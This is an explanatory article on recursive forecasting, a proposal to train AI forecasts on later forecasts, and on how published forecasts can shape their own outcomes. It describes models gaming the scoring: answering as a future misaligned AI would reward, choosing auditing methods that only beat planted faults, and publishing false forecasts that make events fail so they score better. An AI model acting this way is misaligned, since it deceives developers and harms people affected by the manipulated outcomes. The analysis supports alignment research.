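# Training Forecasts on Later Forecasts When the Forecasts Are Published

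## What does it mean to train an early forecast on a later one?

Training forecasts on later forecasts teaches a machine-learning model to predict distant events without waiting for them to happen. The model forecasts the same event several times as the date approaches. It is trained to make each forecast match the next one, which draws on more evidence, and to make the last forecast match the real outcome. The series is called a forecast chain, and each forecast paired with its training target is called a link. The general theory dates from the 1980s. In April 2026 Arun, in *Recursive forecasting*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed using the method on large language models for questions that take months to resolve.

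Training an early forecast on a later one gives feedback sooner than waiting for the outcome. Nobody can check a forecast about next year until next year, and by then the developer has probably moved on to another model. With a chain of forecasts, the developer can train each one on the next after a short wait.

### Scoring a probability

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 for an event, such as 0.40 for "this candidate wins". A single result cannot show whether 0.40 was right, since events with that probability happen fairly often. A developer can give each forecast a penalty that depends on the number and the result. If stating the honest probability gives the lowest average penalty, the penalty is called a proper scoring rule. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule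 that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Brier's penalty was the squared difference (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.40 that a candidate wins. A forecaster who reports 0.40 has a Brier loss of 0.36 if the candidate wins and 0.16 if the candidate loses, for an average of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. A forecaster who reports 0.70 on the same evidence has a loss of 0.09 or 0.49, for an average of 0.33. For any true probability q and report p, the expected Brier loss is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term is the uncertainty of the event, which does not depend on the report. The second is the added loss from misreporting, which is zero only when p equals q.

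The usual way to train a model on such a loss is to grade every forecast against the outcome, using events that are already over to avoid the delay. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, did this with 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. Their model forecast each event on several dates before it closed, searching only news available on each date, and every forecast was graded against the final outcome. Training lowered the model's Brier loss on new events from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores are high partly because the questions had several possible answers, and spreading the probability evenly over the answers scored 0.771. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, used the Brier loss to train a model on yes-or-no questions 7 to 90 days ahead, and the loss on 965 held-out questions fell from 0.186 to 0.165. Because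 28.5% of those questions resolved to yes, always forecasting 0.285 would have scored about 0.204.

So direct grading works, at least over a few months. It uses events that happened between the end of the model's training text and today. That gap is rarely long enough for questions that take years to resolve, unless the developer trains on an old snapshot of text.

### The recursive forecasting proposal

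Arun has a different worry, about what training has taught a model to do with long-range questions. The post describes an imaginary model, Requiem, whose forecasts one week to one month ahead are excellent. In August 2032, its users ask about the presidential election in November. The answer is more polished than Requiem's short-range forecasts, but over the following weeks it proves wrong even about intermediate events that Requiem should have been able to foresee. Training had rewarded Requiem for accuracy only on questions that resolved within about a month. For longer-range questions, a reward model (a second model that rates answers) immediately scored how good the answer looked. Requiem could probably forecast three months ahead, but it had never been rewarded for doing so.

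Arun calls this kind of model a myopic fitness-seeker, meaning its behaviour tracks reward, or something close to it, within a short stretch of calendar time. The proposal is to split the three-month question into pieces that each fit within that stretch.

| Date | What the model must forecast | What grades the answer |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | What it will answer on September 7 | The September 7 answer |
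| September 7 | What it will answer on October 7 | The October 7 answer |
| October 7 | Who will win the election | The result, on November 7 |

The answer to the August question is therefore a forecast of a forecast of a forecast. Each wait is now one month, a range over which the model has learned that accuracy is rewarded.

The scheme depends on the last row, which scores the October forecast against the real result. Without that result, Arun writes, "the AI could make arbitrary predictions as long as they agreed" with the later ones. If a model answers 0.90 on all three dates when the true chance is 0.40, its loss is zero on the first two links. On the third, its expected loss is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.49, about twice the 0.24 expected from an honest answer. The October forecast therefore has to be honest to score well. The best September forecast is then an honest estimate of the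 October one, and the best August forecast is an honest estimate of the September one. A model that could foresee its own later mistakes would gain nothing by copying them, because it would have every incentive to avoid them when making the later forecast. Arun would explain this argument to the model as part of the set-up.

Several conditions have to hold. Developers must keep control of the reward until the last step. A forecaster asked whether misaligned AI systems will seize control may expect those systems to be giving out the reward by then, and may give the answer they would reward. The measurement of the outcome must also be hard to game. Arun gives the example of a model asked which technique will work best for auditing other models, when the developers measure success on test models with deliberately planted faults. The model then has reason to name whichever technique does well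 on the planted faults, even if it misses real ones. No other system should be trained against the forecasts. Finally, the model has to believe the promised grading will happen, which depends on the developer's record of keeping such promises.

### Why honest forecasts do not drift

The chain trains an early forecast on a later forecast instead of on the result. This substitution is harmless because honest forecasts have what statisticians call the martingale property, which means that, on average, the next forecast equals the present one.

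Suppose the August forecast is 0.40, and in September the candidate will get either good news, which has probability 0.4 and would raise the forecast to 0.70, or bad news, which has probability 0.6 and would lower it to 0.20. The average September forecast is 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.40, the same as the August forecast. The two match because a forecaster who expected the September forecast to average 0.45 would already have reason to forecast 0.45 in August. The number that minimises the expected squared distance to a later forecast is the average of that later forecast, so a model that tries only to match the September forecast will report 0.40, as it would if it were scored against the election result.

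Forecasts in an honest chain still disagree, by an amount that is predictable on average. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, prove that the expected sum of squared changes in a rational belief equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, where the uncertainty of a belief p is p(1 − p). In the example, the expected squared change is 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.06, and uncertainty falls on average by the same amount, from 0.24 to 0.18. Summed over every link down to the result, the expected loss of an honest chain that starts at 0.40 is 0.24, the same as for a single honest forecast of 0.40. Close agreement between the August and October forecasts is therefore not in itself a sign of quality, since little news may have arrived or the model may have failed to update on it.

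People do not meet this standard exactly. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than three thousand forecasters of geopolitical events and found about 20% more movement than the forecasters' gain in certainty could justify.

Language models have erred in the other direction. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) checked whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief will change as the model reasons step by step, which it should not if the reasoning is honest. In 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, it did so in a self-confirming direction, with high beliefs tending to rise relative to low ones. On forecasting questions, the larger this effect was, the worse the Brier losses tended to be. The models in that experiment received no fresh news. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025)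 paired forecasting questions with news articles, 1,613 pairs in all, and compared each model's shift with that of a human crowd. The models' forecasts moved far too little. When asked only whether the forecast should go up, go down or stay the same, the best model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time. The models in both studies are well behind those of late 2026, and those in the second were small, so current systems may do better. In a chain of forecasts, a later forecast is a good training target for an earlier one only if the model has taken in the evidence that arrived in between.

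### Temporal-difference learning

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gave the first formal results for training a prediction on the next prediction. In his example, a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. The conventional method corrects the week's forecasts only after Saturday's outcome is known. A temporal-difference method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is made. In the simplest version, the training formula is the conventional one with the next prediction in place of the actual outcome.

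The update as reinforcement learning now writes it, and as Arun uses it, is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

For the election, s is the situation on August 7 and s′ the situation on September 7. V(s) is the August forecast and V(s′) the September forecast. The reward r is 0, because no election result arrives between the two dates. The discount factor γ, which in other applications makes distant rewards count for less, is 1. The expression inside the brackets therefore reduces to V(s′) − V(s), the gap between the two forecasts, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap the update closes. If the August forecast is 0.40, the September forecast is 0.70 and α is 0.1, the August value moves to 0.43. In a language model, the update changes the model's internal weights so that its forecasts rise a little in situations like August's. For the last forecast before the election, the result,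 1 or 0, takes the place of V(s′).

Training an early forecast on the next one can work better than training it on the final result, because a great deal of luck separates the early forecast from the result, which makes a single result a noisy training target. The next forecast averages out some of that luck by using what the model has learned from other cases that passed through a similar stage. Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, measured the benefit on text. They trained small language models to name the topic of a document while reading it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The ordinary method compares the guess after each token with the true topic. Theirs compares each guess with a blend of the later guesses and the true topic, and uses the true topic alone at the end. After four tokens of a newsgroup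 message, their model named the right topic 33.4% of the time, against 27.7% for the ordinary method. On complete messages the advantage disappeared (88.5% against 89.0%). The gain came early in the sequence, where a forecast chain would need it, but sorting newsgroup messages is very different from forecasting elections, and Arun reports no experiment.

The methods also differ in purpose, since Sutton's is meant to make a learner better at predicting, while Arun's is mainly meant for elicitation, which means getting a model to use an ability it already has. Arun hopes the scheme would work fairly well before any training on chains, simply because the model knows how it will be graded.

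### Biases that add up along the chain

A forecast used to grade another forecast may itself be biased. Arun separates errors that enter the chain of forecasts once from errors that enter at every link. If the model lacks the skill to forecast elections well, the resulting error is the same however long the chain is. A bias toward optimistic answers is worse when every instance of the model has it and predicts that the others do too, because the bias then enters at every link.

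Suppose the evidence supports 0.40 throughout, but each forecast is 0.03 above the model's best estimate of what will grade it. The October forecast is then 0.43. In September the model correctly predicts the October forecast, but the extra 0.03 brings its own forecast to 0.46. The August forecast reaches 0.49 in the same way, an error of 0.09. According to Arun, a constant pull toward higher numbers compounds linearly down the chain, as in this milder case, when the model expects a Brier score, and exponentially when it expects a logarithmic one.

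The post's reply is that training corrects the problem. Each tilt produces a visible error, because the forecast doesn't match the model's forecast at the next step, and training penalises that error like any other. Bias can grow over more steps in a longer chain, but training can also counteract it at each step.

This seems right about the direction of the push, but the push seems weak. In the example, each link has a tilt of 0.03, which adds 0.0009 to the expected Brier loss, or 0.0027 over the three links. If the August forecast were scored directly against the election result, its error of 0.09 would add 0.0081, three times as much. With ten links, the ratio would be ten. The correction also has to move backwards through the chain. The August forecast is trained on September's 0.46, which is itself too high, so August can't be fully corrected until September is, and September can't be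 until October is. Arun says the end point depends on how strong the bias was at the start and how efficient the training is.

### When people can read the forecast

In the examples so far, the forecast has no effect on the event. That is safe to assume for rain on Saturday, and in the newsgroup experiment the rest of the message was already written when the model made its guess. But an election forecast can affect the result because voters read it. Arun restricts the proposal to cases where the forecast "doesn't substantially affect the resolution", and warns that a publicly known election forecast could influence the vote and give the model an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

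The post illustrates the danger with an example in which AI companies use recursive forecasting to coordinate on cautious release schedules. They ask whether their competitors will stay cautious for the next six months, and the forecast is that competitive pressure will make most of them speed up. Each company reads this, concludes that holding back alone would achieve nothing, and speeds up. The forecast turns out to be accurate, mostly because the companies believed it. Arun notes that any forecasting scheme runs this risk, whether or not it uses a chain of forecasts.

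A published forecast is one that people, markets or later versions of the model can see before it is graded. The response function q(p) gives the true probability of the event once the forecast p is public. If publication has no effect, q(p) is the same for every p. Suppose a candidate has a 0.40 chance of winning when nobody publishes a forecast, and that a public forecast sways donors and volunteers so that q(p) = 0.30 + 0.5p. Publishing 0.40 raises the true chance to 0.50, so a forecast that was correct while private is wrong once published. Publishing 0.50 is also wrong, because it raises the chance to 0.55. Publishing 0.60 gives a true chance of 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60, which matches the forecast. A forecast that is still correct after publication, so that q(p) = p, is called a fixed point.

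The proof that scoring rewards honest forecasts assumed that q stays fixed as p varies. Publishing the forecast makes q depend on p, so the proof no longer applies. A chain of forecasts has another problem, because a published forecast can influence the evidence that the later forecaster reads, even if the event never changes. Keeping some forecasts secret until they are graded is the natural first remedy, but it has its own difficulties.

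In the example, a model that publishes 0.60 in August can publish 0.60 again in September and October, and over many such elections 60% of the candidates will win. The forecasts agree with one another and match the results, so the developer could not tell from the losses that the chance had been 0.40 before the first forecast appeared.

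## How can a published forecast affect the later forecast that grades it?

Suppose that in August the model publishes a 0.60 chance that a candidate will win, and training then compares that number with the model's September forecast. The August forecast can influence the September one by two routes. In the outcome route, people act on the August forecast, the candidate's real chance changes, and the September forecaster correctly reports the change. In the evidence route, the real chance stays the same, but the August forecast shows up in the news stories, market prices, crowd averages or search results that the September forecaster reads.

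Either way, the two forecasts can end up closer together, which lowers the August loss, but the election results differ. In the earlier example, where a published 0.60 draws in donors and volunteers, 60% of the candidates win, so the forecast matches the results. If the forecast only changes what later forecasters read, 40% win, and an October forecast that is still near 0.60 scores badly. Comparing forecasts with results can therefore reveal an echo in the evidence, but only for the last forecast before the result and only over many events.

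### The outcome route

A published forecast can make an event more likely, as in the donor example, or less likely. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) gives an example of the second kind, which the philosopher Buck described in 1963. An economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and use their land for other things, so the glut doesn't happen and the price may even rise.

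The same can happen with a probability. Suppose a city's hospitals have a 0.60 chance of running out of beds this winter, and that publishing a forecast p makes people cautious enough to lower the chance to q(p) = 0.60 − 0.5p. Publishing 0.60 lowers the chance to 0.30, so a forecast that was correct while private becomes far too high. A published forecast of 0.40 would be accurate, because it lowers the chance to 0.40.

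Social scientists have long argued over whether accurate public forecasts are possible. In his book on economic forecasting, *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that people's reactions make them impossible. He reasoned that if a forecaster corrects for the reaction, people react to the corrected number too, so the corrections never end. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite effect, in which people's reactions make a false prediction come true. In his example, a sound bank fails because its depositors hear that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money.

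In 1954, Herbert Simon showed that Morgenstern's chain of corrections can end for election forecasts, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed the same for economic forecasts. When the forecast is a single probability, the event's true chance can't be below a published forecast of 0 or above a published forecast of 1. So if the true chance changes smoothly as the published forecast rises from 0 to 1, the two must be equal at some value, and a forecaster who publishes that value will be right.

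The argument fails if people's reactions change abruptly at some forecast value. Suppose a city closes a bridge to trucks whenever the published chance of a structural failure reaches 0.5, and that closing it cuts the chance from 0.7 to 0.1. The true chance is then 0.7 if the forecast is below 0.5 and 0.1 otherwise, so no published number is correct. Harel likewise concludes that self-defeating reactions make prediction impossible in at least some cases. Even where a correct number exists, the forecaster can find it only by knowing how people will react.

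Harel would call a forecast self-fulfilling only if people believed it and acted on that belief. A scientist's forecast of how many newspaper stories about scientific articles will appear might come true only because newspapers run stories about the forecast. If no editor believed it, Harel would not call it self-fulfilling. The distinction doesn't matter for training, because the forecast earns a better score either way.

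Arun's story of AI companies that each speed up because they read a forecast that the others will is much like Merton's bank run, in which a depositor who expects the others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw first. Suppose that a trusted forecast of 0.90 for general caution would keep most of the companies cautious, and that a forecast of 0.10 would set most of them racing. Either forecast could then come true, and the developer couldn't tell from the losses that the model had published the worse one. The effect could be much stronger than in an election, because a handful of companies decide the outcome and all of them read the forecast, whereas many voters never see an election forecast.

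### Effects on elections and epidemics

The best measurements of the outcome route come from elections. In the first of two experiments in *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020), 4,151 Americans read about an imaginary Senate race. Presenting the forecast as a probability made the race seem much more one-sided. People who read that the candidate they agreed with would get 55% of the vote expected a vote share of 56.5% on average, while those who saw only the 87% chance of winning implied by the same polling expected 64.6%.

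The second experiment was a voting game with 1,171 people, who each started with $15. In every round, the software assigned each player to one of two teams and displayed a randomly chosen vote share and chance of winning for that team. Voting cost $1 and, according to the instructions, raised the team's chances. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. They voted less often as the displayed chance of winning moved away from 50%. A chance 20 points above 50% lowered voting by 3.4%, and a chance 40 points above lowered it by 6.9%. The displayed vote share had no detectable effect.

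A forecast that lowers turnout hardly changes the leader's chance of winning unless it discourages one side more than the other. Westwood and colleagues found no evidence of such a difference between players on the leading and trailing teams. But they suspect there was one in the 2016 presidential election, because the websites that published win probabilities had mostly left-leaning audiences. If so, the forecasts were self-defeating, since they favored Clinton and discouraged people who would have voted for her.

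Experiments in real elections have found smaller effects. Before the 2010 elections for governor, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *One in a Million*, showed voters in 13 states a real poll, either the one with the narrowest gap between the candidates or the one with the widest. The close poll added 2.5 percentage points to voters' estimate of the chance that fewer than 100 votes would decide the race, but official records showed no effect on whether they voted. In 2014 the researchers mailed postcards with similar information to about 80,000 households. That experiment covered 1.38 million voters, including those who got no postcard, and the researchers ruled out that a close poll raised turnout by more than 0.8 percentage points compared with a lopsided one.

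These findings are consistent with the voting game. Gerber and colleagues showed people polls, and vote share made no difference in the game either. But neither team gave real voters different win probabilities before a real election. Westwood and colleagues also cite a French case in which turnout was 12 percentage points lower in overseas territories that voted after exit polls had come out, though an exit poll is far more conclusive than a forecast made in August. Gerber and colleagues point out that political elites, as well as voters, may respond to such information.

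A forecast of 0.60 published in August therefore probably changes few votes directly. It could have more effect through donors, volunteers and party officials, who have more reason to follow forecasts, but none of these experiments tested those groups.

A published forecast may change the course of an epidemic, but the size of this effect is unknown. *Performative Time-Series Forecasting* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop for Covid-19 in which a forecast of many deaths leads to stricter rules, people move around less, and fewer of them die. A reassuring forecast has the opposite effect. The paper's method predicts how people's movements will change, then uses that prediction to forecast deaths, and it was more accurate than standard methods. This shows that movement helps to predict deaths, but not how much the forecasts changed movement, because people also respond to the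 deaths already reported and to orders they would have received anyway. To separate these causes, researchers would need forecasts that varied for reasons unrelated to the epidemic, for example because they were chosen at random for publication.

### The evidence route

The evidence route requires people to change only what they write, trade or predict. Suppose the candidate's chance stays at 0.40 throughout, and the model publishes 0.60 in August. Newspapers quote the number, and traders who trust it push the price on a prediction market up to 0.60. In September, the polls alone would lead the model to forecast 0.40, but it gives the market price equal weight and forecasts 0.50. The August forecast's penalty is the squared gap between the two forecasts, which is 0.01. It would have been 0.04 if the model had relied on the polls alone in September. Repetition of the August number moved the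 September forecast half of the way from 0.40 to 0.60, an echo weight of 0.5, and reduced the penalty by three quarters.

A published forecast may have moved a betting market on the night of the 2018 congressional elections, as Westwood and colleagues describe. At about 8:15 p.m., FiveThirtyEight's live forecast jumped to a 60% chance that Republicans would win the House of Representatives, because its method drew biased conclusions from partial vote counts. Around the same time, the odds of a Republican win on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50%, and the yield on US government bonds briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Financial experts doubted that the bond movement was noise, because little else was happening at that hour. FiveThirtyEight soon changed its method. Most votes had already been cast, so the error could hardly change the result, but anyone who checked the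 forecast against the betting market would have found that the market seemed to confirm it. The case isn't conclusive, since the traders could see the same partial counts.

Using an earlier forecast is sometimes reasonable. The August forecaster may have read a poll that is now behind a paywall, or an interview that has since been taken down. It may also have spent much longer on the question. A September forecaster who lacks that information should give the August number some weight, because the number reflects some of it.

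Repetition does harm when the later forecaster already has the evidence behind the earlier forecast and so counts that evidence twice. Suppose the race starts at even odds, and an August poll justifies raising the chance to 0.60, which is odds of 3 to 2. The August forecaster publishes 0.60, and the market settles there too. In September the model takes the same poll and the market price as inputs and combines them as if they were independent evidence. Multiplying the odds gives 9 to 4, or a probability of 0.69. The extra 0.09 reflects no new information. If the forecast has also reached a crowd average and several newspaper articles, it can look like four or five sources agreeing.

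A later forecaster often can't tell whether a published 0.60 is based on a poll that has since been lost or on nothing. If early forecasts are usually honest and well informed, giving them weight makes the later forecast more accurate. But it also lowers the penalty for an early forecast that is wrong, so a model can benefit from later forecasters' trust without deserving it.

### Language models that see other forecasts

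Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warned that a model can copy human forecasts it finds by searching or that were in its training text. For example, people had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and had explained their reasoning in public. A model that finds such a market can match the crowd's accuracy with no forecasting skill. The researchers were warning about how to interpret test scores, and didn't measure how often models copy.

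The ForecastBench test regularly gives language models 500 questions about future events. Half of the questions come from prediction platforms, and in one version of the test the prompt includes the platform's forecast. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that several models simply repeated that forecast. The answers of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the forecasts in its prompts. They matched exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference was half a percentage point. The supplied forecasts were usually about ten days old, so the model would have done better to look up the current ones.

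Copying the market price was still sensible, because the models forecast much worse without it. In *The Copier Line*, a forum analysis of ForecastBench's data, Dominus (2026) compared runs in which the same models answered the same questions with and without the price. On a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50, the median run scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.93, so the models lost some of the gain by adjusting it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) likewise reports that the crowd's estimate is the most powerful single input on market questions.

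Researchers who want to measure a model's own skill therefore hide the market price from it. In *TimeSeek* (2026), ten models forecast 150 markets at five points in time, and the prompts left out the market prices "to prevent anchoring". A model that searches for articles may still find the price in one of them. Bastani and colleagues expect this problem to grow, since more capable models may look up prediction markets without being asked.

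The wording of the request also matters. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models the quarterly reports of US companies and a summary of professional analysts' forecasts, then asked them to forecast the next quarter's earnings per share. In one version of the task, the models gave their own number. In the other, they gave an adjustment to the analysts' average and were instructed to keep it close to zero unless the report gave strong evidence for a change. The second version raised the share of answers inside the range of the analysts' forecasts from 41.1% to 59.5%, but it also increased the average error against the earnings that companies later reported.

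That increase may come largely from unusual cases. The average error rose by 10.8, although the prompt allowed adjustments of no more than 3 in either direction, which suggests that the analysts' average was very far off for some companies. The share of forecasts that beat the median analyst changed by only 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance, while the share that beat the best analyst fell by 7.4 points. Both versions of the prompt included the analysts' forecasts, so the experiment measured the effect of telling a model to start from them, not the effect of including them. Wang and colleagues did compare models with and without the analyst summary on another task, ranking companies by how their share prices moved after the report, and the summary made almost no difference on average.

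For a forecast chain, this suggests that a September prompt asking for a revision of the August forecast would produce more repetition than one asking for a fresh forecast. A direct test would be better, because no model in these experiments read its own earlier forecast. A model might trust its own reasoning more than a market price, or it might spot flaws in its own reasoning more quickly.

### Have AI forecasts influenced human crowds?

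Later forecasters may also read crowd averages, so it matters whether AI forecasts have begun to influence those averages. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for this influence on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and receive scores for accuracy. Spiro first tested whether different AI models make the same mistakes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for each of 568 yes-or-no questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Spiro calculated the error in each answer as the probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no).

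The errors of the three models had an average correlation of 0.77. Some questions had resolved before the models' training ended, so the answers may have been in the training data. Spiro therefore removed the 27% of questions on which all three gave the right answer with near certainty, after which the correlation was 0.78. All three also leaned toward yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro cites earlier work in which the errors of individual human forecasters had correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. He concludes that the three models behave like a single forecaster with some noise added.

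The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models are. Both errors in each pair subtract the same outcome, and this alone makes them correlated. If two people independently picked random numbers between 0 and 1 for events that happen half the time, their errors, as Spiro defines them, would have a correlation of 0.75. The models clearly weren't guessing at random, and their shared lean toward yes is a real similarity, but we can't tell from the correlation alone how much of their reasoning they share.

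Spiro then tested whether the Metaculus crowd had moved toward the AI models' answers after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. For 179 questions that were open both before and after the release, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first forecast after February 1, 2023. The crowd had moved slightly toward the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But the crowd was also learning more about the events, which would move it toward an accurate AI forecast anyway. After Spiro accounted for movement toward the actual outcome, the remaining movement toward the AI answer had a coefficient of 0.023, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

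A coefficient of 0.023 means that if the AI answer was 10 percentage points above the crowd's earlier forecast, the crowd moved toward it by about a quarter of a point. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the data are compatible with no influence and also with a movement of up to about three quarters of a point. That upper limit is small, but the coefficient for the crowd's movement toward the true outcome was only 0.061. The study may therefore have missed an effect of the AI answers as large as that movement.

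The test was also weak, with only a 23% chance of detecting a true effect as large as the estimate of 0.023. With 179 questions, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect was 0.063. Precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so reliably detecting an effect of 0.023 would take about 1,300 questions. Spiro's suggestion of about 500 therefore seems too low.

The timing made an effect less likely too. Spiro measured the crowd about two months after ChatGPT appeared, when few people can have been using it to forecast, and the AI answers came from models released later. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled. The crowd's Brier loss on the 568 questions was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models, so an experienced forecaster had little reason to follow the AI. The result is some evidence about a skilled crowd in early 2023, but weak evidence about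 today's crowds or less expert readers.

In a third test, Spiro compared the subjects on which people and models were too confident that events would happen. Across five subjects, such as economics and health, human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.87 before ChatGPT's release and −0.28 afterwards. With only five subjects, and only 60 questions in the later period, the change could easily be chance. Spiro attributes the early similarity to models learning human biases from their training text. If so, published forecasts can also reach a later forecaster through its training, even if it doesn't search for them when it makes its forecast. In a chain that runs for years, the September forecaster may be a new version of the model, trained on text that includes articles about the August forecast.

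### Why the influence may grow

People have more reason to follow AI forecasts now than they did in early 2023. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5 had a difficulty-adjusted Brier loss of 0.101 on ForecastBench, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy (lower is better). They projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, but in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported that AI models had probably already reached parity. By August, according to Dominus, an AI system called Cassi scored 76.6 on market questions, ahead of the superforecasters at 75.6.

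That lead is too small to show that Cassi is better, as the institute pointed out. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the comparison was unfair because the human forecasts all dated from July 2024 while the AI models kept improving. The objection matters less for whether AI forecasts influence people than for who forecasts best, because people will consult an AI forecast if it is about as good as an expert's and much easier to get.

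Market prices and AI forecasts can also influence each other. Dominus describes a July 2026 test by the *Financial Times* in which an AI system matched the market at forecasting the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to its own output, the system relied on services that track market prices. If traders also rely on AI forecasts, market prices will partly reflect the models' earlier forecasts.

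Copied AI forecasts move some crowd averages less than others. Metaculus publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and Spiro notes that a few people copying an AI forecast may not move it noticeably. But if forecasters with more than half of the total weight submit the same AI number, that number becomes the median, and a model that looks up the median in September will get back its own August forecast.

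## Which forecast earns the best score once forecasts are published?

Suppose a wind farm needs to find enough investors by November, and in August a widely read AI model publishes a probability that it will. The numbers here are invented. If the model publishes nothing, the project has a 0.30 chance. Investors are more willing to commit when the forecast is high, so publishing a forecast p makes the true chance q(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. Publishing 0.30 would raise the chance to 0.35. The only forecast that stays correct once published is 0.40, which is called the fixed point.

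A forecast of 0.40 doesn't earn the best score, even though an honest model that accurately predicts investors' behavior would publish it and, over many such projects, 40% would be funded.

### Grading against the result

The expected Brier loss is still (p − q)² + q(1 − q), the inaccuracy of the forecast plus the uncertainty of the event. When the forecast has no influence, the forecaster can reduce only the first term, but here the published forecast changes q, and so both terms.

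| Published forecast | True chance afterwards | Inaccuracy (p − q)² | Uncertainty q(1 − q) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The total simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1p, so the lower the forecast, the lower the loss. The best-scoring forecast is therefore 0, which is false because one project in five still finds investors. This error adds 0.04 to the loss, but the low forecast deters enough investors to make failure more predictable, which reduces the loss by 0.08.

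Publishing a forecast of 0 also makes the projects more likely to fail. Out of 100 such projects, 20 succeed after a forecast of 0, compared with 30 after no forecast and 40 after an honest one. A developer who compared two models by average Brier loss would choose the one that publishes 0. To see the problem, the developer would have to check how often events with a forecast of 0 happen.

The incentive arises because publishing a number gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome. After publishing 0.40, it has a loss of 0.36 if the project succeeds and 0.16 if it fails, so it does better when the project fails. Lowering the forecast to 0.38 lowers the true chance to 0.39. The forecast is now 0.01 too low, which adds 0.0001 to the loss, but the uncertainty term falls by 0.0021. A small departure from the honest forecast adds almost nothing to the loss, while influencing the outcome can reduce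 the loss by much more.

*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, compares this to a betting market. A trader who holds many securities that pay out if a candidate wins may overpay for a few more when the purchase makes the win more likely, because that raises the value of the securities the trader already holds.

The Brier loss rewards pushing an event toward whichever result is already more likely. If the response function for the wind farm were 0.3 + 0.5p, the honest forecast would be 0.60 and the best-scoring one would be 1, which would raise the true chance to 0.80. This incentive is weaker when people react against a forecast. In the earlier hospital example, where q(p) = 0.60 − 0.5p, the honest forecast is 0.40. The best-scoring one is 0.425, which makes people slightly more cautious and lowers the chance of a bed shortage to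 0.3875. The loss falls only from 0.24 to 0.2388, because raising the forecast lowers the true chance and the gap between them widens quickly.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown in a simpler model that proper scoring rules can reward this kind of manipulation. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give an example with traffic. If jams on Route A are hard to predict, a forecaster can falsely announce a terrible one so that all drivers take Route B, where traffic is easier to predict. The forecast for Route B is then accurate, and nobody finds out that the forecast for Route A was wrong, whereas the developer in the wind farm example could still count the successes.

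### How common and how large is the dishonesty?

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show that the wind farm result isn't due to an unlucky choice of numbers. Their paper, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, grew out of the forum post. They assume a forecaster that knows how the world will respond and picks the report with the best expected score. Researchers call such a report performatively optimal.

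Their first result covers every strictly proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster whose forecast doesn't influence the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting their true belief. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function that has this probability as its only fixed point, but some other forecast scores better.

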